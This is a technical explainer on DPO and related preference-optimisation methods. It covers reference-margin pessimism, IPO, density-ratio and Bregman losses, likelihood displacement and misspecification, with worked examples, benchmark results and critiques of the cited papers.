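Meng and colleagues used the average log-probability per token when they found that the two orders agreed on only about half of their training pairs after DPO. Chen and colleagues' definition uses the probability of the whole answer, which falls with every extra token and so puts chosen answers at a disadvantage, since they tend to be longer. On the AlpacaFarm validation data, Chen and colleagues measured a ranking accuracy of 40–42% for four public preference-tuned models with whole-answer probabilities, and 53–54% with averages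 per token. Some of these models came from RLHF, so low ranking accuracy isn't specific to DPO.

To see how much of this the reference explains, Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy of a perfectly fitted policy. For whole-answer probabilities, the median over a range of β values was between 93% and 99%, far above what the models achieved. But this calculation requires the true share of people who prefer each answer, and the data contain only a few raters' votes on each pair. Where the raters were unanimous, Chen and colleagues used a share just below 100%. If 80% of people prefer C to A, three raters will all choose C about half the time, and the calculation then treats a 4-to-1 preference as a near certainty. The real models probably fall short of a perfect fit, but this estimate of the gap is unreliable.

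Ranking accuracy is also only a rough measure of behaviour. Suppose a policy gives the answer "I don't know" a probability of 0.01, and can word a helpful answer in a million ways, each with probability 0.0000005. It then gives a helpful answer 50 times as often as "I don't know". Yet if the labels prefer one of those helpful wordings to "I don't know", the pair has a policy margin of −9.9 and counts as a ranking error. In the three-answer example the margin does describe behaviour, because each answer stands for all the policy's possible answers of that kind.

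### How training slows on pessimistic pairs

Chen and colleagues also followed individual pairs during DPO training of GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. For Pythia, they report that when the validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the policy widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

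They prove that a pair is in the right order exactly when its loss is at most

−log σ( −β × reference margin )

The loss at which a pair's order changes is the negative logarithm of the required share in the table above. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. At β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.13 for a pair with a reference margin of −20, and to 0.009 for one with a margin of −47. We therefore can't tell from a low average loss which answers the policy favours.

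Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, using each pair's weight in the gradient. This weight normally starts at 0.5 and falls as the policy margin rises above the reference margin. If β = 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1, the weight is σ(−2), or 0.12, although the policy still favours the rejected answer. Without the reference margin, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.73. They call this loss of weight before the policy favours the chosen answer "premature satisfaction".

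Whether training on this pair slows down too early depends on how many people actually prefer the chosen answer. In their example, the implicit reward gap is 2, so the policy already predicts that 88% of people prefer it. If the true share is 88%, labels in the opposite direction balance the remaining gradient, and the pair needs no more training. If the true share is 99%, training has slowed down too early, because the weight is small while the policy's prediction is still far from the true share.

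Yuan and colleagues calculated reference margins on the UltraFeedback training set for three models built on Llama 3 8B: the base model, a fine-tuned version, and that version after SimPO training. Stronger references were pessimistic less often, but even the SimPO model was pessimistic on about 45% of the pairs. These margins use whole-answer probabilities, so some of this pessimism is probably due to length. The results still show that a better reference won't remove the problem.

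### Do DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives?

Yang and colleagues turn these pairs into a theorem. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair,

reference margin > −(reward gap) / β

This is the condition for the optimal policy to give the chosen answer the higher probability. The pair with C chosen over A violates it, since −1.79 is below −1.39.

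An estimated 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, on a version of UltraFeedback labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. The reference margins have a standard deviation of 46.7, while the correction from the reward (the reward gap divided by β) averages only 0.20. That average implies a reward gap of 0.02, which would mean a 50.5% preference for the chosen answer if the rewards were in units of log-odds. Such a weak preference is hard to believe, so the rewards probably aren't in those units. A 75% preference would give a correction of 11, and about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition if the margins are roughly normally distributed. The spread of the margins is therefore the more useful finding, since it shows that differences in reference margin can easily outweigh an ordinary preference.

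The theorem itself fails under the assumptions of DPO's derivation. To show that a violation separates the two methods, Yang and colleagues start from RLHF's optimal policy, raise the policy margin of the violating pair slightly, and observe that the DPO loss falls. But they count only labels that favour the better answer. If 80% of people prefer C to A, one label in five favours A, and raising the margin increases the loss on those labels:

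| Policy margin, C over A | Loss if every label favours C | Loss if 80% of labels favour C |
|---|---|---|
| −0.41 (RLHF's optimum) | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.154 | 0.513 |
| 1.39 | 0.041 | 0.676 |

The last column has its minimum at −0.41, the same place as RLHF's optimum. The argument from the middle column doesn't depend on the violated condition, so it would apply equally to a pair where the reference favours the better answer, and would imply that DPO and RLHF differ on every pair. This contradicts the other half of the theorem, whose proof uses Bradley–Terry frequencies. Chen and colleagues give the general result that, with the true label frequencies and a sufficiently flexible model, both methods lead to the same ratio of probabilities, with no condition on its sign.

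Yang and colleagues concede part of this in an appendix, where they note that DPO's substitution of the policy for the reward holds whatever the sign of the policy margin, and that RLHF's optimal policy also favours the rejected answer on these pairs. They defend RLHF by arguing that this is the correct trade-off between reward and KL penalty. With a perfect fit, the same defence applies to DPO.

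Their argument does apply to datasets with one label per pair. If a policy can fit each pair separately, the middle column applies, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. But in RLHF, an explicit reward model trained on the same single labels also lowers its loss by widening the reward gap without limit, and a policy trained on a large enough gap would overcome any reference margin. In practice, both methods depend on the model generalizing across similar pairs and on when training stops.

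Limited training is the more practical concern. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space", where the policy margin is above the reference margin but still below zero. A policy that starts at the reference and gradually improves on a pessimistic pair has to pass through this region while the pair's weight shrinks. The policy may stop there because training ended too soon or because the optimum lies there, as it does for C over A. The policy margin alone isn't enough to tell which.

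The remaining disagreement is about goals. It is reasonable to want the policy to favour the chosen answer on every pair, but neither DPO nor RLHF with a KL penalty guarantees this, so it requires a different objective.

### Removing the restraint

Yuan and colleagues change one line of DPO. They replace a negative reference margin with zero, so the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β × ( policy margin − max(0, reference margin) ) )

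On pairs where the reference favours the chosen answer, this is the same as ordinary DPO. On pessimistic pairs, where the reference favours the rejected answer, the weight stays above one half until the policy margin reaches zero. The change is moderate when β is small. At β = 0.01, a pair with a reference margin of −47 starts with a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5.

To isolate the effect, they trained the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback with each loss. They also tried DPO with an extra fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers.

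| Method | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Held-out pairs with a positive policy margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 55.9% |
| DPO with fine-tuning loss | 26.1 | 56.3% |
| Clipped reference margin | 28.8 | 60.4% |

In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the clipped model's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO across their main benchmarks, but that version uses a SimPO-trained reference and requires an additional margin of 10. These two additions raise the score in the table from 28.8 to 34.7, so clipping accounts for less than half of the total gain over DPO.

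Clipping also changes what the log-ratio measures. Consider only C and A, with β = 1 and 80% of labels favouring C. The reference margin is now zero for a label favouring C, but still +1.79 for a label favouring A. The loss is lowest when the policy writes C 3.2 times as often as A. The reference writes A six times as often as C, so the log-ratio gap is log 19.2. If we read this gap as an ordinary implicit reward, it would mean that people prefer C by 19 to 1, when the true odds are 4 to 1. Clipping therefore brings the policy closer to people's choices here but makes the implicit reward a less accurate measure of them.

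Yang and colleagues instead add a bonus to the RLHF objective, equal to a constant γ times the average policy margin over the training pairs. After an approximation, their loss is

loss = −log σ( β × ( policy margin − reference margin ) − γ × ( 1/ref(y⁺) + 1/ref(y⁻) ) )

The extra term is meant to be larger on difficult pairs, where the reference gives the answers low probabilities. But it is enormous for whole answers. If both answers have 100 tokens, each with probability one half, the term is about 6 × 10²⁹ at γ = 0.25, the value used in the main experiments. Every pair then has a weight of 1 whatever the policy is, and the reference has no effect on the gradient. Either the experiments used a rescaled term, or they tested giving every pair the same weight.

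With Llama 3 8B Instruct, this method scored 26.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1 for DPO and 25.9 for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it scored 32.6, compared with 28.9 for DPO and 30.0 for SimPO. The Arena-Hard lead over DPO is larger than the reported 90% confidence intervals, but the lead over SimPO is not.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference worse by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected answers from part of the data. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO or their own method. The last two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1.

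| Data used to worsen the reference | Pessimistic pairs | DPO | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

The constrained method clearly performs better with the worsened reference model. But that model was also the starting point for training, and a larger share of damaging data left fewer pairs for the preference stage, so the decline in scores doesn't isolate the effect of the reference margins. Yang and colleagues call their method robust, although it scored 34.0 with the same judge when it started from the undamaged model.

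Yang and colleagues also propose a stricter version that requires a minimum policy margin γ on every pair. Its loss subtracts both the reference margin and max(0, γ − reference margin), which add up to max(γ, reference margin). Apart from smoothing, this is the clipped loss that Yuan and colleagues derived in a different way, with a threshold of γ. Yang and colleagues treat the stricter version only theoretically, but they tested plain clipping as a baseline, and it scored 23.9 against 34.0 for their main method. They give no DPO score from that judge on the undamaged model, so the result doesn't show whether clipping improved on DPO.

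Training a model further to rank the preferred answer higher can eventually make the answers it writes worse. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, as judged by GPT-4, for the answers Pythia 2.8B wrote during DPO training. Both improved at first. As the policy moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. They saw a similar pattern when they multiplied the reference margin by factors from 0 to 2, with the two measures moving together more closely when the reference had more influence.

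### Decide which pairs should keep it

DPO already needs the reference log-probabilities, so a developer can calculate every reference margin before training with almost no extra compute. For each pair with a negative margin, σ(−β × reference margin) is the share of people who must prefer the chosen answer before a perfectly fitted policy will favour it too. If some pairs have several labels, the developer can compare this threshold with the share who actually preferred the chosen answer. With β = 0.1 and a margin of −47, the threshold is about 99%, so a perfect fit will leave the policy favouring the rejected answer unless almost everyone prefers the chosen one.

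The next step is to find out why the reference favours the rejected answers. Comparing the total margin with the margin per token shows which pairs are pessimistic mainly because the chosen answer is longer. Grouping the margins by who or what wrote the answers also helps, because a model tends to give its own text a higher probability than another model's. If the reference wrote the rejected answers and a stronger model wrote the chosen ones, most pairs may be pessimistic regardless of quality. A negative margin in either case doesn't show that the reference would behave badly when it writes its own answers.

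The developer can read a sample of the remaining pairs to see whether the restraint is useful. If the label is wrong and the reference favours the better answer, the restraint limits the damage. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that clipping may amplify such errors. If the labels instead correct a real fault, such as a habit of agreeing with the user's mistakes, the restraint makes the fault harder to correct. In that case the developer can lower β, clip the margin on those pairs, or choose a different reference as described in the previous section.

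An evaluation of the trained model should report reward accuracy and ranking accuracy separately for the pessimistic pairs. Low ranking accuracy on these pairs is a reason to examine what the policy writes, but it doesn't invalidate the policy's implicit reward. Ordinary DPO is safer for a model that will only score answers, because its reward gap still gives the preference odds when the fit is perfect, which is no longer true after clipping.

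## Check whether training reaches the intended ratio

With a perfect fit, the gap in DPO's implicit reward between two responses gives the odds that one is preferred to the other. Training can fail to reach this fit even with good labels and a sensible reference model. The labels may not define a finite gap, training may stop at a point that depends on the loss, or the policy may be unable to represent the right rewards.

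### One label per pair

Suppose the data contain a single comparison of C with A, and C won. Let m be the implicit reward gap, which is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss is −log σ(m), and its slope is −σ(−m), which is negative for every m. A larger gap therefore always lowers the loss:

| Gap m | Predicted preference for C | Loss | Growth of C's probability relative to A's, at β = 0.1 |
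|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

If 80% of people prefer response C, the implicit reward gap should be 1.39, but the loss doesn't make training stop there. More labels for the same pair help only if some of them disagree.

Hu and colleagues point out that in a dataset with one label per pair, the minimisers of the DPO loss don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. The reference model still matters in practice, which they attribute to constraints such as early stopping and weight decay. The size of a large implicit reward may then depend more on the learning rate and the number of steps than on anyone's preference.

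An explicit reward model has the same problem, but its rewards are finite when its training ends. When the policy is then trained on those rewards, the KL penalty limits how far it can move to increase them. DPO has no such second stage. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this as the loss of an important source of regularisation, which can leave DPO with a policy that always gives the same answer.

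### IPO sets a finite target

Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses a different reward. The reward of an answer is w(y), its chance of beating an answer drawn from a fixed pool. This can't leave the range from 0 to 1. With the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy is

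opt(y) ∝ ref(y) · exp( w(y)/β )

and the loss for a labelled pair is

loss = ( log-ratio gap − 1/(2β) )²

With a single label, the log-ratio gap now has a finite target of 1/(2β), which makes the implicit reward gap one half. At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the ratio of C's probability to A's is about 148 times its value under the reference model, and the loss rises if the ratio grows further. If a share q of the labels favours C, the best implicit reward gap for that pair considered alone is (2q − 1)/2, or 0.3 when q is 80%.

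In the three-answer example, the win rates w of A, B and C are 0.42, 0.58 and 0.73. At β = 0.1, IPO's optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.14, 0.35 and 0.51, whereas DPO's gives C a probability of 0.997. IPO's implicit reward gap between C and A is 0.31, the difference between their win rates. Someone who read this as a DPO reward gap would conclude that 58% of people prefer C to A, but 80% do.

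An answer's win rate also depends on which answers it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the IPO optimum as a function of the preferences, the pool of compared answers and the reference model, which separates the effect of the pool from that of the reference model. In this example the pool hardly matters, since the gap between C and A stays between 0.30 and 0.33 whatever the mix of answers in it. With cyclic preferences, changing the pool can reverse the order.

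*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, so it pushes too hard on pairs where the answers are close and too little on pairs where one is clearly better. The objection applies when a policy can fit each label separately. If 99% of people agree on one pair and 60% agree on another, and each pair has a single label favouring the answer most people prefer, both end with a gap of 0.5. Under IPO's own objective, the second gap should be 0.1. IPO's bound stops the gap from growing forever, but a single label doesn't show how many people agree with it.

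The bound also limits how much IPO can correct the reference model. Chen and colleagues show that when the reference margin is below −1/(2β), a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. At β = 0.1 this threshold is −5, which is small compared with the spread of reference margins that Yang and colleagues measured. IPO at that β would therefore leave most pessimistic pairs in the wrong order.

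IPO doesn't produce clearly better policies than DPO. In a comparison that Kim and colleagues compiled for Llama 3 8B Instruct, IPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (46.8 versus 48.2) and higher on Arena-Hard (36.6 versus 35.2).

### A density ratio with a ceiling

Methods that learn from sets of chosen and rejected answers have a similar problem. The observed density ratio p⁺/p⁻ is infinite for an answer that appears only in the chosen set and zero for one that appears only in the rejected set. Long answers rarely appear twice, so almost every answer in a real dataset has one of these two values.

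Takahashi and colleagues replace it with the relative density ratio, which has a mixture of both piles in the denominator:

p⁺(y) / ( t · p⁺(y) + (1 − t) · p⁻(y) )

Here t is again the share of answers marked as preferred, and the ratio can't exceed 1/t. If the reference model wrote all the answers, the denominator is the reference model itself, so the target for π/ref is p⁺/ref, as in DDRO. The new method (RDRO) differs in estimating a ratio that stays finite. With T for the log-ratio of an answer, the losses are

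chosen answer: (1 + t) · log(1 + exp(T)) − T

rejected answer: (1 − t) · log(1 + exp(T))

For an answer that appears only as chosen, the loss is lowest at exp(T) = 1/t. If t is one half, training raises the answer's probability until it has doubled, and would lower it if it went higher. The loss also keeps the factor that multiplies each answer's gradient between −1 and t for chosen answers and between 0 and 1 − t for rejected ones, so one extreme ratio can't dominate a training step.

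The ceiling limits T only from above. For an answer that appears only as rejected, the loss keeps falling as T goes to minus infinity, so a very negative log-ratio from this method may still come from a single label.

Takahashi and colleagues also prove a better error bound than DDRO's, one that doesn't divide by the square of the smallest answer probability. But it still bounds the squared difference between two probabilities. If an answer should have a probability of 8 × 10⁻³¹ and the policy gives it zero probability, the squared error is only about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, even if the ratio should be two instead of zero. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about the ratios of individual long answers.

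The experiments measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. On data with only one answer per prompt, RDRO scored 12.6 and 17.3 with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. DDRO scored 12.1 and 15.7, and KTO scored 9.9 and 9.3. RDRO's lead was statistically significant for both models. On data made by splitting pairs into single answers, RDRO and DDRO scored about the same. DPO, which could use the pairing, did better than RDRO with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (12.4 against 8.8) and slightly worse with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model (16.0 against 17.1).

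KTO had a large lead over DDRO in Higuchi and Suzuki's tests but had no lead in those by Takahashi and colleagues, who used one learning rate for all methods. The models and data also differed, but this is evidence that the learning rate partly explains the lead.

### Many losses with the same optimum

When the labels do define a finite gap, every loss in the Bregman family has its minimum there. Kim and colleagues construct the family as follows. Let R be the odds, according to the implicit reward, that the rejected answer beats the chosen one, so R = exp(−m). Let D be the true odds. Take any strictly convex function h and measure the distance between D and R by

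h(D) − h(R) − h′(R) · (D − R)

This is a Bregman divergence. It measures how far the curve of h at D lies above the tangent drawn at R, so it is zero only when R equals D. Nobody knows D for a given pair, but Kim and colleagues show that averaging the following loss over the labelled pairs gives the same result up to a constant:

loss = h′(R) · R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

Each choice of h gives a different loss. The last three columns below show how strongly each loss pushes towards a larger gap, relative to its push at m = 0, where training normally starts.

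| Loss | Formula | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + R) | 1.8 | 1 | 0.24 |
| KLIEP | R + log R | 4.2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Least squares | R² − 2/R | 27 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Scaled Basu power, λ = 0.5 | R^1.5/6 − 1/(2√R) | 10 | 1 | 1.4 |

KLIEP is an older method for estimating density ratios. Kim and colleagues introduced the scaled Basu power loss, whose general form is R^(λ+1)/(s(λ+1)) − R^(−λ)/(sλ). They set s to 4 so that its gradient matches DPO's in size at the start of training. At λ = −0.5 the loss behaves much like DPO, and a larger λ emphasizes pairs that the policy already predicts confidently more heavily.

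If 80% of labels favour C over A, all four losses have their minimum at m = 1.39, because the labels favouring A keep the gap finite. If every label favours C, none of the losses has a finite minimum. The logistic loss is then the mildest, because its gradient fades as the gap grows. The KLIEP gradient never falls below half its starting size, and the gradient of the least-squares loss, or of the Basu loss with a positive λ, eventually grows with the gap. The four losses therefore share an optimum only on data where labels conflict or where similar pairs limit each other's gaps. On datasets with one label per pair, the three alternatives to the logistic loss make unbounded rewards a worse problem. Kim and colleagues observe that a larger λ spreads the implicit reward gaps more widely.

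Their policies still improved. On the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, they used GPT-4 to compare each Pythia 2.8B policy's answers with the dataset's chosen answers. Entropy measures the diversity of the policy's output.

| Loss | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 33.5% | 3.51 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | 48.5% | 2.90 |
| Least squares | 50.5% | 2.91 |
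| Scaled Basu power | 57.0% | 3.01 |

Every win rate in this test is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with 200 prompts. If there were 200, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a lead of 8.5 points is suggestive but not conclusive. The lead was larger on summaries of Reddit posts, at 61% against 47%. With Mistral 7B, changing the loss raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 19.1. The headline score of 55.9 for Llama 3 8B Instruct comes from applying the new loss to SimPO's reward, which scored 53.7 with the logistic loss.

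An alternative, f-DPO, replaces the KL penalty with a different divergence, which changes the optimum. Its best version won 53.5% of dialogue comparisons, but entropy fell to 2.37. Kim and colleagues' losses avoided this trade-off between win rate and entropy.

None of these tests shows which loss brings the implicit reward closest to the true odds, because a policy can score well with the judge even if its loss overshoots the right gap. Two models trained on the same data with different losses may have different reward gaps, although in theory both should converge to the same ones.

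### When chosen answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it falls whenever the rejected answer loses more probability than the chosen one. When both lose probability, this is called likelihood displacement. The chosen answer then has a negative implicit reward, even though its reward is higher than the rejected answer's, as the label requires.

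This can happen at the exact optimum. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost always answers C. People prefer B to A two times in three, but B's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.003 because C is better than both. The log-probability falls by an average of 4.7 for chosen answers and 8.4 for rejected ones, taken over all pairs of different answers. Displacement is harmless here because the lost probability goes to the answer people like most. It is more worrying if the probability goes to answers that no labeller has seen.

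Won and colleagues explain displacement through the entropy of the normalised ratio, which measures how widely the distribution proportional to π/ref is spread. They argue that training concentrates probability on answers that were already common if this entropy is lower than the reference model's, and spreads probability more evenly if it is higher. Chosen answers tend to be common under the reference model, so they lose probability when training spreads it more evenly. Won and colleagues expect high entropy when preferences depend on many qualities at once, as in general instruction-following, and low entropy when they depend on only one, such as factual correctness.

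Won and colleagues support this with a qualitative argument rather than a proof, and their argument leaves out a case. In the example with β = 0.1, the normalised ratio puts 99.9% of the probability on C, so its entropy is about 0.01, compared with 0.90 for the reference model. By their account, probability should concentrate on the common answers, but here it concentrates on the rarest one, and the chosen answers lose probability on average. So entropy alone doesn't determine whether displacement occurs.

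Their measurements are also hard to interpret. To estimate the entropy, they trained Mistral 7B with β · log π as its reward. The estimates ranged from 464 to 696 on UltraFeedback, compared with 375 for the reference model, and from 694 to 882 on Magpie-Pro, compared with 418. Chosen answers became less likely during DPO on both datasets, as predicted. But the entropy of a text distribution grows with the length of the texts, and this reward made Mistral's answers much longer in Liu and colleagues' runs. In another experiment on Magpie-Pro, Won and colleagues made four estimates of the same quantity from policies trained with ordinary DPO. These ranged from 236 to 426 and were mostly below the reference model's 418, although they suspect that the lowest is a measurement error.

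A more useful experiment compared DPO with a variant that raises the probability of chosen answers but not of rejected ones. When trained on Magpie-Pro, the variant scored 19.6 on Arena-Hard, within the range of 18.5 to 23.4 for DPO at different values of β. When trained on a second dataset, it scored 24.0, below all four DPO runs. The variant did better than DPO on question-answering benchmarks. Preventing displacement therefore seems to help a model keep its knowledge but make it a somewhat worse assistant.

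### Holding the total probability steady

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trace displacement to what the pairs leave undetermined. When labellers never see C, the policies (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) fit equally well. Im and colleagues add a penalty that favours the first, because it leaves the combined probability of A and B at 0.9:

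penalty = λ · ( log( ( π(y⁺) + π(y⁻) ) / ( ref(y⁺) + ref(y⁻) ) ) )²

For real answers, they replace each probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, since whole-answer probabilities are too sensitive to length. They make the same change in the DPO loss and call the result N-DPO. The penalty then no longer literally conserves probability. If the mean token probability of a 100-token answer falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the penalty barely changes, but the answer loses 87% of its probability. The penalty works more as a restraint on large changes to the tokens in the pair. It would also penalize useful displacement, such as the move from A and B to C in the earlier example.

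In their analysis of single tokens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in an answer was typically around −10. At β = 0.1, one such token lowers the implicit reward of the whole answer by 1, which is enough to reduce the probability that the answer is preferred from 50% to 27%. The concentration of large drops in a few tokens helps explain how a policy can keep writing well while whole chosen answers become much less likely. The penalty affects improbable tokens most, and it made these extreme drops smaller.

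| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO | Change on seven benchmarks, DPO | Change on seven benchmarks, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 7B, fine-tuned | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, and the benchmark columns show the average change from the model before preference training. Im and colleagues report a relative gain of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama, but the gain calculated from their scores for DPO and N-DPO is 15%. Length normalisation could account for part of any gain, though they found that the penalty helped beyond that. Adding the same penalty to SimPO slightly lowered its AlpacaEval 2 scores for Mistral and Llama but raised its score for OLMo from 5.2 to 8.7.

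Simply keeping the probability of chosen answers high worked less well. With Llama, DPO with an added fine-tuning loss scored 4.1, and DPOP, a variant that rewards a higher probability for chosen answers, scored 15.9. Both scores were below the untrained model's 18.8.

### A policy that cannot express the reward

Unlimited labels and perfect optimisation still don't guarantee the right ratio, because a model's parameters may not allow it. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee show which reward DPO then learns. Let n(i, j) be the number of comparisons between answers i and j. Among the implicit rewards that the policy can express, DPO finds the one that minimises

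Σ n(i, j) · KL( true preference between i and j ‖ predicted preference between i and j )

If the policy can express the true reward, that reward minimizes this sum regardless of how often each pair was compared. Otherwise DPO can't fit every pair exactly, and it fits the most frequently compared pairs best.

Their example has three answers with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, so the second answer is the best. The reference model gives each answer one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). Dividing by the reference and taking logarithms gives the implicit reward, up to a constant:

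( βθ, −βθ, 0 )

The third answer's reward is halfway between the other two for every θ, so no θ gives the true rewards, which are (1, 2, 0) after subtracting 1 from each.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers. The true gap between them is 1, so the best fit is βθ = 1, and the implicit reward is (1, −1, 0). This predicts the common comparison perfectly but ranks the second answer, which is the best, last. At β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the policy is (0.367, 0.301, 0.332). The expected reward falls from 2 under the reference model to about 1.97. Optimising the RLHF objective over the same policies can't lower the expected reward if the reward model is accurate, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option.

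Gopalan and colleagues ran this example with two sets of comparison counts:

| Comparisons 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3 | θ after DPO | Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 1.90 |

People's preferences and the reference model are the same in both rows. Only how often each pair was compared differs, and this change moves the best answer from first place to last. With IPO, θ moved in the same directions but less, to −0.10 and 0.10. Both DPO values agree with the exact minimum of the loss at β = 1, so the failure doesn't depend on a large β or on poor optimisation.

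### AuxDPO

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an extra number δ to each training answer's implicit reward in the loss. If δ could take any value, it could fit all the labels by itself and the policy would learn nothing. So AuxDPO restricts the δ values to changes in reward that wouldn't affect the RLHF policy, at least for small steps away from the reference. This means that the average of δ(y) times the gradient of log ref(y), over answers from the reference model, must be zero.

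In the example, this requires the first two answers to have the same δ. The δ values can then make up for the mismatch with the third answer, but not the gap between the first two. That gap is −1, so the policy has to satisfy 2βθ = −1 regardless of the comparison counts. With β = 1, θ is −0.5 and the policy is (0.19, 0.51, 0.30), with an expected reward of 2.20.

AuxDPO ranks the best answer highest but puts answer 3 above answer 1, the reverse of their true order, although Gopalan and colleagues write that it maintains the correct ordering. No policy in this family can rank all three correctly. The implicit reward is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), so the log-ratio remains a faulty score even when the policy is good. Adding δ would correct the score, but only for training answers, because δ doesn't exist for new ones.

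The theory holds when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 in the example, and the exact RLHF optimum is −0.053. At β = 1, the values are −0.50 and about −1.0, so AuxDPO moves θ only about halfway to the optimum. Language-model training commonly uses a β of 0.1 or less. Gopalan and colleagues don't report the β they used in their language-model runs.

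A second difficulty in moving to large models is that the example has more answers than parameters. In actual training, as Gopalan and colleagues note, the parameters far outnumber the labelled answers. The few gradients from a batch lie in a space of eight billion dimensions, so they will almost certainly be linearly independent, in which case only δ = 0 satisfies the restriction exactly. The implementation replaces the restriction with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps δ away from zero. In large models, δ may therefore act as an adjustable allowance for labels that are hard to fit, which could help for reasons other than misspecification.

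AuxDPO did well in the tests. They trained three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, either on part of the test dataset or on UltraFeedback, and measured how often the policy gave the correct answer a higher score than a wrong one. AuxDPO improved on the starting model more than DPO did in all 12 comparisons, and IPO beat it in only one. They also had Llama 3.1 8B write answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

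| Training data | Before | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO's 12-point gain over DPO is remarkable for a change in the loss, particularly on questions unlike the training data, but it doesn't show that misspecification was the cause. The gain came from runs that updated all the parameters, where the policy should have the least trouble expressing the reward. AuxDPO also had a marked advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, as the theory would predict. The experiments didn't include RLHF, so they don't establish whether AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution. They also measured the policy's own scores and answers, not the accuracy of the log-ratio as a reward.

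### Compare the fitted gaps with repeated labels

A developer can check for inflated gaps by collecting several labels for each pair in a sample of the training data. With DPO, about 80% of labels should favour the higher-scoring answer when the gap is near 1.39, and over 99% when it is near 5. If agreement is still only 80% for pairs with a gap near 5, the order may still be useful, but the gaps are too large to read as log-odds. For IPO, a developer should compare the gaps with differences in win rate.

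Recording the log-ratios of chosen and rejected answers separately during training also helps, because the loss depends only on their difference. If both fall steeply, sampling from the policy shows which answers became more likely. Listing the lowest token log-ratios shows whether a few tokens account for most of the fall.

To test for misspecification, the developer can train twice on the same pairs, doubling the weight of one kind of comparison in the second run, and score the same answers with both policies. If the policy can express the true reward and the labels are plentiful, the two runs should rank the answers alike. A reversal means the ranking depends on how often each kind of pair was compared. Two runs with the same comparison weights but different random seeds show how much of the disagreement is noise.

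## Test the reward on new answers and look for shortcuts

A reward can fit its training pairs and still score new answers wrongly. The usual test is reward accuracy on held-out labelled pairs, which is the share of pairs where the preferred answer gets the higher reward, with a tie counting as half. Much of the literature calls this the reward's ranking accuracy, but Chen and colleagues use that name for the accuracy of the policy's own ordering.

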